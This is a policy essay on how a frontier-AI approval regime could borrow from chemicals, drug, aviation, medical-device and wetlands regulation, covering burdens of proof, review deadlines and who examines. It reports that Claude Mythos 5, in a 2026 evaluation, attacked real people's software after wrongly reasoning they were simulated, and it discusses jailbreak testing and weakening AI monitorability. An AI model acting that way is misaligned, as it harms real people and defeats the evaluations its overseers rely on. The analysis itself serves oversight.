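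A developer could argue that any bad result came from an artificial test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK institute recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a flaw even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. During one of the institute's evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through the software they relied on, having reasoned that they were part of a simulation. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked even where, if asked directly, it stated that the attack would harm real people.

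A bad result is therefore decent evidence for refusing a model, but a good result is only weak evidence for approving it. Under the Waddenzee standard, an official today could not approve any frontier model, because no evaluation removes reasonable scientific doubt about how it will behave in the world. The "unreasonable risk" standard in California's driverless car rules and US chemicals law is more workable because it lets an official weigh imperfect results and give reasons. According to Kavanaugh, American courts usually ask whether an agency's decision was reasonable and reasonably explained.

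Comparisons between models may be more reliable than absolute scores. OpenAI found that models that did better in its warnings test also tended to do better in real use, even though the test understated every model's performance. A statute could therefore base its test on whether a new model is more dangerous than one already on the market, much as the FDA compares a new medical device with its predicate. Under either system, small increases in danger could add up unexamined.

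Whatever the wording of the legal test, evidence of safety can quickly go out of date. OpenAI warns that a test environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that the evidence that gave it confidence in one generation may not be enough for its successor. An approval that covered future versions would therefore cover models nobody had tested. Sexton describes a finding of safety as "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and would make decisions to block or release a model temporary and as reversible as possible.

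### Testing the safeguards instead

A regulator could ask the narrower question of whether the developer's protections work. These include filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who gets access, monitoring that catches suspicious accounts, and security against theft. The EU's new rule on AI-generated sexual images already uses a similar test.

The advantage is that outsiders can attack a safeguard and time how long it holds. The UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported that the institute's experts needed minutes to find a general way past one generation of models' safety rules and several hours for a later generation, roughly a 40-fold improvement. They still got past the protections of every system they tested.

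A law demanding safeguards that nobody can bypass would block every deployment, as White House officials found when they briefly asked Anthropic for that guarantee. A law could instead require safeguards to withstand attack by a skilled team for a stated number of hours, and require the developer to detect the attack. The team would need a fixed budget, and the regulator would have to make the test harder as attackers improved.

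Such a test would also judge the protections as a system. The imaginary model has a leak rate of 2.4%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 91% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. If the developer closes the account after three attempts, the chance falls to 7%, even though the model and its laboratory score are the same. The attacker may open another account, so the regulator would have to test identity checks as well. An examiner can still settle these questions in weeks, unlike the question of everything the model might ever do.

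The test could become a check on paperwork. Confirming that a developer has a monitoring policy takes much less work than attacking the monitor, and an overworked examiner may settle for it. Illinois's audits tend toward this kind of check, since they cover compliance with the developer's own framework. Sexton points out that the FRONTIER Act provides for a lot of checking of developers but would not require anyone to decide before launch whether a model should be blocked. A test of safeguards is substantive only if a developer whose safeguards fail cannot release the model.

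Some risks also come more from the model than from its users. Filters on dangerous requests would not have prevented the July attack at the UK institute, where nobody had asked Mythos 5 to target real people. The main safeguard against that kind of behaviour is a second AI system that monitors the first one's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A monitor that worked in tests of one model may therefore not justify approving the next.

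For misuse of a model that the developer keeps on its own servers, testing the safeguards is the better option, because the evidence is stronger and the developer can fix what fails. These tests don't help when the model's weights are public, because anyone who runs a copy can switch the filters off. The regulator can then judge only the model itself.

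## Burden of proof and deadlines: what happens when the regulator cannot decide

Tests of a frontier model will often leave an official unsure whether the model is safe. The outcome then depends on the statute's rules about who bears the burden of proof and what happens if the regulator misses its deadline.

Suppose that, after all the testing, the best estimate is a 30% chance that a model fails the legal test, and that whoever bears the burden of proof must show their case is at least 90% likely to be right. Failure is only 30% likely and compliance only 70% likely, so the regulator cannot refuse the plan if it must prove failure, and the developer cannot launch if it must prove compliance.

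The required level of certainty matters too. If the test is only which answer is more likely, as it usually is in American civil courts, the developer wins whoever bears the burden, because 70% is more than half. The burden then decides only cases that are almost evenly balanced, but it decides many more under a demanding standard like the Waddenzee judgment's "no reasonable scientific doubt". A legislature can also set a very low bar. US chemicals law lets officials restrict a substance that "may present" an unreasonable risk, and a 30% chance would probably be enough.

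Wherever the burden of proof falls, some decisions will be wrong. Suppose a hundred developers each filed a model with a 30% chance of failing the legal test. If the regulator had to prove failure, about 30 models that should have been stopped would be released. If developers had to prove that their models passed, about 70 acceptable models would be held back. Putting the burden on developers makes sense only if a bad release does much more damage than a needless delay.

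### New chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, shows how much the default rule matters. In 2016 Congress kept the law's 90-day review period but changed what happens when it ends.

Under the original 1976 law, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. If the agency raised no objection, the company could then go ahead. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, calls this a "shot clock" and points out that the 90 days ran out whether or not the EPA had reviewed the chemical.

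According to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished and What Comes Next*, companies did not have to produce new safety data before filing. This gave them a reason not to run tests, since the results might give the EPA grounds to object. The agency could require data as a condition of approval, but only if its staff spotted the problem and acted before the review period ended.

Under the old law, the EPA made a formal finding on only about 20% of new chemicals, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. It "dropped" the other 80% from review and let them go to market. Many of the dropped chemicals may have looked harmless after a quick comparison with similar ones, because agency scientists had built a database that let them estimate the hazards of untested substances. But the EPA did not have to publish its conclusions, so outsiders could not tell a chemical it had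 cleared from one it had barely examined.

Since June 2016, a company may not start making a new chemical until the EPA makes a finding on it. If the agency finds that the chemical is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead without restrictions. If the agency finds that the chemical presents or may present such a risk, or has too little information to judge, it must restrict or block the chemical. Before June 2016, a lack of data worked in the company's favor.

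The EPA completed 2,267 cases under the new rule between June 2016 and April 2025. It allowed 777 chemicals (34%) without restrictions and 1,001 (44%) with them. It blocked 23, either outright or until the company did more testing, though a federal appeals court later cancelled nine of those orders. Companies withdrew the remaining 466. So the change mainly led to many more conditional approvals, with very few refusals.

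### The backlog

The EPA estimates that making a finding on every chemical increased its workload about fivefold. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* says the law allows up to 180 days, and that the EPA often gets the applicant's permission to take longer. Applicants have good reason to agree, because an official who must decide immediately can always find the information insufficient. If the EPA misses the deadline without an extension, the statute requires it to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for a decision.

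On 1 June 2026 the EPA had 571 cases waiting, including requests for exemptions from full review, down from 584 in January, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The American Chemistry Council's industry tracker shows that 416 of the 453 chemicals under full review in mid-2026 were past the 90-day limit, and 307 had waited more than a year. The EPA is not responsible for all of the delay. In April 2025, 136 of its 427 pending full reviews were waiting for the company to supply information or sign an order.

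Manufacturers say the delays are expensive. In SOCMA's survey *TSCA Section 5 Reform Critical to American Manufacturing* (August 2026), 82% of respondents reported losing business because of long reviews and 70% had cancelled projects. These percentages are probably too high for the industry as a whole, because SOCMA is a trade association that was lobbying for faster reviews, and companies with a grievance are the most likely to respond. Still, nearly half said that delays were slowing the development of alternatives to PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals", and of other advanced products. If they are right, the delays also harm the public, because customers keep using the older substances in the meantime.

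### Attempts to change the chemicals law again

Republicans in Congress have tried to speed up the reviews. In October 2025 Representative Gary Palmer, who chairs the House subcommittee in charge, said he expected a bill to make the EPA keep to its timeline, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Ready Plan for Changes to Commercial Chemicals Law* (2025).

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion draft of legislation to modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), which followed in January, would narrow the EPA's review to a chemical's intended and known uses, plus any others the agency foresees as "more likely than not". A use that officials thought 30% likely would be excluded, however dangerous it was. For a general-purpose AI model, a similar clause could exclude most of the misuse that worries regulators, since any particular attack is unlikely.

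The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* (2026) reports that a Senate draft would loosen the test for exemptions, such as the one for chemicals made in small amounts. The test now requires that a chemical "will not present" an unreasonable risk, and the draft would require only that it "is not likely to". Full reviews already use "not likely". Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican, argued that companies were abandoning safer alternatives in America and moving investment to Europe and China. At a hearing on 4 March, members of the Senate committee largely agreed that the draft needed more work, according to E&E News' *Enthusiasm lacking for Senate Republican TSCA offering*.

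Congress then postponed the changes and extended the EPA's power to charge companies fees only until 11 December 2026 (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). The fees pay for about a quarter of the new-chemicals programme (Bergeson & Campbell, *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act*, 2026). In November the Democrats won both chambers, which Aidala calls a sea change (*The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026). That probably makes a looser test harder to enact.

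If the fees lapse, companies will wait longer for decisions. Before 2016, a shortage of reviewers would have meant that more chemicals reached the market unexamined. The default rule therefore affects who wants a well-funded regulator. Companies that cannot sell without a decision have a reason to pay for faster ones, as drug companies agreed to do.

### Drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline

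In 1991 the FDA took 33 months on average to review a new drug. Under a law passed the next year, companies began paying fees, and the agency promised to decide on 90% of applications by a target date. The target was initially 12 months for most drugs and six for urgent ones. Congress shortened the 12-month target to 10 months in 1997. By 2001 the average review took 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

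If the FDA misses its target date for deciding on a drug, the drug is not automatically approved or rejected. But the agency could lose the fees that pay its reviewers if it misses too many targets, so the reviewers have a strong reason to decide on time.

Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, worked with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn to study how the FDA's deadlines affected drug safety. Their paper, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the company for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. These estimates were very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for withdrawals of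 1.3 to 27.8.

The FDA said it could not replicate the numbers. Its deputy drug chief, Douglas Throckmorton, also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*). Carpenter counted a little over a quarter, so the two sides disagreed about which drugs belonged in which group. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told reporters that the agency would not approve a drug that was not ready, and could always refuse one (CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*).

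Carpenter admitted in July 2008 that his team had missed four or five warnings, and said some were also missing from the FDA's records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* reports that, after correction, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The rate is still three times as high, but the groups had only about 13 and 11 such drugs, so reclassifying a handful would change the difference a good deal.

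*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined when the FDA approves drugs and what happens afterwards. For urgent drugs still under review, the chance of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. Among 337 drugs submitted from 1993 onwards, those approved near a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The paper suggests that reviewers run short of time at the end, when they settle the label warnings and the plans for managing risk.

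Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had responded to the 2008 study, disputed this one too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found "several clear errors" in the data and said the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they fixed the errors and accounted for those explanations, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), which covers 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, also found that drugs approved near a deadline had more safety events later. Their rate was 1.9 times that of other drugs, a smaller effect than Carpenter found. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, so speed alone does not seem to be the problem. The FDA may finish easy cases early, while drugs with awkward evidence may run up to the deadline and cause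 more trouble whenever they are approved. This is unlikely to fully explain Carpenter's results, because his comparison group included drugs that overran the deadline, which were presumably harder still.

Something similar happens without any legal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea gave 18.64% of their approvals in December, more than double the average for the other months. Approvals also bunched at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these periods had significantly more adverse effects, and neither their novelty nor their type explained the difference. Cohen and colleagues think officials rush to finish work before these dates and favour approval because approvals are visible immediately, while the harm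 from a bad drug may take years to appear.

One study roughly estimates that rushed drug reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. It could not measure how many patients benefited from getting drugs sooner, so it does not show whether the rush does more harm than good. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that time pressure lets some bad drugs through, though how many is very uncertain. An AI evaluator will probably face the same pressure, especially if its budget depends on speed.

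### A tester that runs late

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) asks Congress to require CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. If it missed the deadline for an evaluation because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

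Two weeks later, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, criticised the plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). She points out that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and doubts that the roughly $100 million a year implied by a House draft would prevent that. Running tests is fairly cheap, but CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for the few people who know how to design them. She suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a time-limited extension instead, or that Congress should make sure CAISI's funding keeps up with its work.

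OpenAI would start the requirement only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, which answers part of the objection. But the company has an obvious interest in not waiting, and new models may arrive faster than the government can hire. Khan accepts that there is real value in not letting a single government censor stand between a company and its customers. She worries about catastrophes, which neither a published warning nor a later lawsuit can undo.

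CAISI could not refuse a model under this plan, so a missed deadline would mainly deprive the public of test results that the developer would otherwise have to publish. If Congress added the same clause to a law that let officials refuse models, it would bring back the chemicals rule it abandoned in 2016.

### Thirty days for a 45-day review

Suppose a law gives evaluators 30 days to examine a model, and the examination takes 45. If the regulator's silence counts as approval, the developer launches on day 30 with a third of the testing undone. If silence counts as refusal, the developer launches on day 45, provided the model passes.

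A product that would earn $10 million a day misses $150 million in revenue over the extra 15 days. The company ultimately loses less than that if customers buy later, and more if they sign a long contract with a rival. Users also go without the new model for two weeks, which hardly matters to someone drafting emails but could matter to a security team that needs a better model to find flaws before attackers do.

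If silence means refusal, and the regulator has one team and receives a new model every 30 days, each model waits 15 days longer than the one before it, and the twelfth waits 210 days. A review that is only slightly too slow therefore turns into a backlog like the EPA's. Seven months is a small part of the life of a chemical that may sell for decades, but developers replace frontier models so often that the same wait could make one obsolete before anyone can buy it.

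If a plan is approved automatically when the regulator misses its deadline, the same team also falls behind. If it finishes each evaluation even after the model has launched, the second model gets 15 days of testing before its release and the third gets none. From then on, the regulator examines only models that are already on the market.

Both rules also invite abuse. If silence means approval, a developer can benefit from answering questions slowly, so the law has to stop the clock whenever the regulator is waiting for an answer. If silence means refusal, an official can block a model without ever giving a reason that the developer could appeal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, people can sue to make a late agency take an action the law requires, but courts dismiss such suits if the law leaves the action to the agency's discretion. A statute that treats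 silence as refusal therefore needs to give the regulator a firm duty to decide.

A time limit can also be too short from the start, as with the 30 days that US officials had to rule on the exploration plan for the Deepwater Horizon well. Khan's extension would deal with the occasional hard case, but it would only postpone the problem for a team that always needs 15 more days.

The default after a missed deadline could reasonably depend on whether the developer can withdraw the model once it is released. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, a missed deadline might allow release to a limited group of vetted customers while testing continues. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar for drugs, a "holding tank" in which regulators would re-examine some of the approvals they made in busy periods before those approvals take effect. If the developer plans to publish the model's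 weights, a missed deadline should count as a refusal.

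## Who examines the plan: government staff, private verifiers or the developer

A regulator that keeps missing deadlines can hire more examiners or delegate the work. The developer's own engineers know the product best and cost taxpayers nothing, but their employer wants it approved. A private certifier is more independent, though the developer usually chooses it and pays its fees. Government staff have the least commercial reason to favour the developer, but they are the hardest to recruit on a public salary.

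### Boeing's engineers as the FAA's examiners

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to private people. An aircraft maker divides a new design into certification plans. Each plan covers part of the aircraft and lists the applicable safety rules and the evidence the maker will produce. The FAA decides which plans its own engineers will judge. For the rest, a unit inside the company reviews the evidence and signs the finding of compliance on the agency's behalf. Boeing has had such a unit since 2009. When the 737 MAX crashed, Boeing chose and paid the unit's roughly 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

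The main reason for delegating is cost. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

The MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. Originally, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed readings from two kinds of sensor, and moved the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, and let a single sensor trigger it. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

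By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The agency at first kept the safety review that covered MCAS, then handed it to Boeing's unit, believing the software was a minor change to an existing system. Keeping a decision with government staff doesn't help much, though, if the company controls the facts they use. The FAA never delegated the decision about what pilots had to learn, but its staff relied on what Boeing told them. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS. The manuals and training therefore left MCAS out. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

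The official inquiries disagreed about how much to blame delegation. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that extensive delegation need not compromise safety, but that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department found the delegation system sound and warned against dismantling it. The House transportation committee was harsher, reporting in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several members of the delegated unit knew this and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the unit's members who responded reported undue pressure.

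Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a company's unit, and it may not delegate findings on new safety-critical features until it has checked the assumptions behind them. Companies must disclose such features, and managers may not interfere with the unit's work. But in February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing could still retaliate against unit members through pay and furlough rankings. In 2019 the FAA had also taken back the job of issuing the final inspection certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks.

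An AI developer that tests its own model under California's or Illinois's law has more freedom than Boeing's certification unit had, because no agency decides which findings to make itself. Aviation delegation also relies on decades of detailed technical rules, so a Boeing engineer certifies that a part meets a written standard. An AI company's staff would have to decide what the standard should be while their employer has a launch date to meet.

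### Notified bodies and the PIP breast implants

Europe's notified bodies will certify some AI systems under the AI Act. They have assessed medical devices since the 1990s, and the device makers pay their fees.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. From about 2001, PIP filled most of them with a cheaper industrial silicone that nobody had approved for implants. According to the facts before the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. TÜV did not examine PIP's business records or test an implant. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived.

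French health officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures. By then, some 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. The company's founder went to prison, and TÜV has said that it was also a victim of the fraud. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act on signs that something was wrong.

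Who pays probably explains only part of this failure. TÜV had thousands of other clients and could easily have afforded to lose PIP. The rules let it examine the company's quality system and documents without opening an implant, which was cheaper for both of them. An inspector paid differently but using the same checklist would probably have missed the silicone too. An FDA inspector visited the plant in 2000, and the agency listed at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice. That visit concerned saline implants and came before PIP switched silicone, so it is only weak evidence about how well government inspectors perform.

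The EU's 2017 medical device law requires surprise audits at least every five years, with tests of samples. It limits how long one lead auditor can audit the same company. National authorities, joined by experts from the Commission and other countries, also had to vet again every notified body, the organisations that audit manufacturers and certify their devices.

About 80 certifiers had assessed devices at the time of the scandal, but only 20 had qualified when the law took full effect in May 2021, because many others had dropped out or were waiting for approval. By October 2022 certifiers had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, while more than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by 2024. The Commission said the usual wait was 13 to 18 months. To keep hospitals from losing products they relied on, the EU in 2023 extended the old certificates to the end of 2027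 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. The examiners who qualified were better but fewer, and the shortage kept devices that had passed only the weaker review on the market for several years.

### What CAISI can do with $15 million

In the United States, the government examiner would presumably be CAISI, which the Commerce Department has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the center's 2026 budget at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute counts only 20 to 30 full-time employees. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the money and more than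 three times the staff.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its staff can see what the model itself can do. This access is good, but developers provide it voluntarily.

The work of examining models is growing quickly. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone released Mythos, GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, set a target of eight published reports on frontier models in 2027 if Congress raised the centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million and funded 34 new posts, and four if it did not. Published reports are only part of the centre's work, but a regulator that could refuse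 a model would have to give reasons for each decision, which takes longer than a confidential briefing.

More funding would help less with hiring staff than with buying computing power. According to the America First Policy Institute, most federal technical staff can earn at most $195,200, while the median software engineer at the leading AI companies earns more than $500,000. All six teams on NIST's *Careers at CAISI* page were closed to applicants at the end of September.

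The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, including $24.6 million to develop tests and standards and $13.7 million to monitor the field and run evaluations. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a larger centre costing $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. These sums are much smaller than the $1.8 billion that Elwell quoted for aircraft. AI has few frontier developers, so cost, which drove the FAA to delegate, is a much weaker reason to delegate here.

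Congress has been offering less. In June, a House committee approved $20 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that insufficient but withdrew his amendment for $100 million because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Government testing also depends on who runs the government. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, called for publication to resume (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research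 on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

In October, the White House was planning to move three senior officials from the centre (CAISI) onto its own staff, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others thought proximity to the president could bring it influence and money (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). The centre may need more influence. It seems to have tested Fable 5 a few days before the government forced it offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision.

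### Licensed private verifiers

Under several current bills, the government would license private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess AI developers, and would set the level of risk they must check for. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who helped develop the idea, defends it in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026). An IVO would examine the product itself, as a crash test does, whereas an auditor under Illinois's law checks whether a company kept its own promises.

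Hadfield replies to people who would rather just fund CAISI that the tests don't exist yet, and that somebody has to build them quickly and rebuild them as models improve. She argues that a market of licensed verifiers would attract investment and talent that now go almost entirely into building AI.

The Institute for Progress and Hadfield disagree about how much rebuilding the tests need. The Institute expects a good test suite to last many years before it needs major updates, in which case the government could pay for it once and share it. Recent evidence supports Hadfield. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in hours of skilled human work. For an early version of Mythos in March 2026, it estimated a length of at least 16 hours for tasks that the model finishes half the time, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR described this estimate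 as at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

But an IVO's customers are the developers, so the market will develop whatever developers pay for. A developer gains from a fast, cheap and respected certificate, and has little reason to pay extra for a test that its model might fail. Hadfield's scheme relies on the government to prevent this by setting the standard and licensing only verifiers that meet it. To do that, officials must be able to tell a good test from a bad one, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to bring in from outside government.

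Sexton, who treats IVOs as a serious option, warns that they could become rubber stamps because the labs pay them, and that private firms would find it harder to get classified information. Depending on clients for income is a bigger problem for IVOs than it was for TÜV because IVOs would have so few clients. If six developers divided their business equally among three verifiers, each verifier would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left.

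One remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, with industry fees funding the system. That seems the most useful single change to the IVO idea, since a verifier would no longer lose a customer by failing its model. However, the proposed fees are opt-in, so a company that disliked its auditor might be able to leave.

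Private verifiers also need supervision. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would give that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and no authorised budget. The FAA's 45 supervisors at least worked in an established office with written standards to enforce.

### What existing AI auditors have managed

No licensed independent verification organization has yet examined a frontier model, so the evidence comes from groups that examine models by invitation. Hadfield credits METR, Apollo Research and Transluce with the strongest independent work, and notes that they depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

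Outside examiners often can't fully test the version that is released. Britain's institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration before launch, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that the institute also found a substantial gap between the early version of Mythos it reviewed and the finished one. Early testing can still improve a model, as it may have with GPT-5.5, but it can't support a legal finding about a different version. A statute that relied on outside examiners would have to guarantee them the release version and enough time to test it.

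New York City has the longest experience with mandatory private audits of AI, though the audits cover hiring software, not frontier models. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor compare how often it selects people of different sexes and races, and must publish a summary. The city set no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep the tool. A 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Some of the others may not have used such tools, or may have decided that the law's narrow definition excluded theirs. Employers make that decision themselves, and city officials learn of it mainly through complaints.

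## How often regulators refuse, and what the numbers show

Little can be learned about hiring software from New York's 18 published audits, because they leave out employers that decided the law does not cover them. Refusal counts similarly leave out plans that developers never file. Outside drug regulation, agencies with the power to refuse tend to reject 1% or fewer of the plans they receive. Critics take this as proof that the agencies approve anything, while defenders reply that developers have learned not to file bad plans. The refusal rate alone is not enough to determine which side is right.

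### Fourteen vetoes in fifty years

In the United States, anyone who wants to put rock, soil or dredged mud into protected waters, which include many wetlands, needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Section 404(c) of the Clean Water Act lets the EPA overrule the Corps and prohibit the use of a site if the fill would have an "unacceptable adverse effect" on municipal water supplies, shellfish beds, fisheries, wildlife or recreation areas.

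The process starts in one of the EPA's regional offices. If the regional administrator is not satisfied that a project will avoid such effects, the office publishes a proposed veto and takes public comments, usually with a hearing. It then sends a recommendation to headquarters. Headquarters gives the developer 15 days to offer a fix, then makes the final decision.

According to EPA's fact sheet *Veto Authority*, the agency completed this veto process only 14 times between 1972 and January 2023. For comparison, the fact sheet gives an average of about 74,000 permitted activities a year, based on the Corps's reports for 1987 to 2018. Eight of the vetoes fall in those 32 years, or roughly one for every 300,000 activities.

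Measuring vetoes against all 74,000 makes them look rarer than they are. Most of the 74,000 are small jobs, such as laying a pipe across a stream, that go ahead under general permits the Corps has issued in advance for whole categories of work. Only a few thousand projects a year get an individual review, and the veto rate among those is still probably no higher than one in 10,000.

Most of the vetoes also came within a single decade. EPA's *Chronology of CWA Section 404(c) Actions* lists none before 1981, then 11 by November 1990, against projects including a landfill, a shopping mall, a duck-hunting pond and several dams. The next came almost 18 years later, in 2008, when the EPA stopped a flood-control scheme in Mississippi. It has since stopped a coal mine in West Virginia (2011) and the Pebble mine in Alaska (2023).

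### The Pebble mine

The Pebble deposit in southwestern Alaska holds copper, gold and molybdenum. It lies in the watershed of Bristol Bay, which has some of the world's largest wild salmon runs. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Bristol Bay and the Pebble Mine* (2026) traces the dispute over mining it from the early 2000s, when the Canadian company Northern Dynasty Minerals began exploring there.

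The EPA proposed restrictions in July 2014, before the company had applied for a permit. The company sued, and a judge ordered the EPA to stop work on the veto while the case continued. The EPA settled in May 2017, under President Trump. It agreed to begin withdrawing its proposal, and the company agreed to apply for a permit within 30 months. The EPA withdrew the proposal in August 2019, two months after warning the Corps that the mine "may have substantial and unacceptable adverse impacts" on fisheries.

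The Corps's environmental study of July 2020 found that the mine would permanently affect more than 2,000 acres of wetlands and 100 miles of streams, although it rated the cumulative effect on commercial and recreational fishing as "minor to moderate". In August the Corps said it could not permit the mine as proposed and asked for a plan to make up for the damage. It found the company's plan inadequate and denied the permit in November 2020.

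While the company was writing that plan, an environmental group released recordings of company executives talking to investigators posing as investors. A House committee concluded in 2022 that the mine's backers had tried to trick regulators by applying for a small mine that they meant to expand later. A regulator that judges only the plan in front of it is vulnerable to this tactic. An AI developer could likewise file a plan for a limited service and expand the service after approval, unless the law requires it to file again.

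Meanwhile, fishing and environmental groups had sued over the EPA's 2019 decision to drop its proposed veto. A district judge dismissed the case because he thought the law left that choice to the agency. The appeals court disagreed in June 2021, ruling that the EPA's own regulations let it withdraw a proposed veto only if unacceptable damage was not likely. The EPA admitted that its withdrawal did not meet that standard, the district court cancelled the withdrawal, and the veto process resumed. The agency issued its final veto on 30 January 2023.

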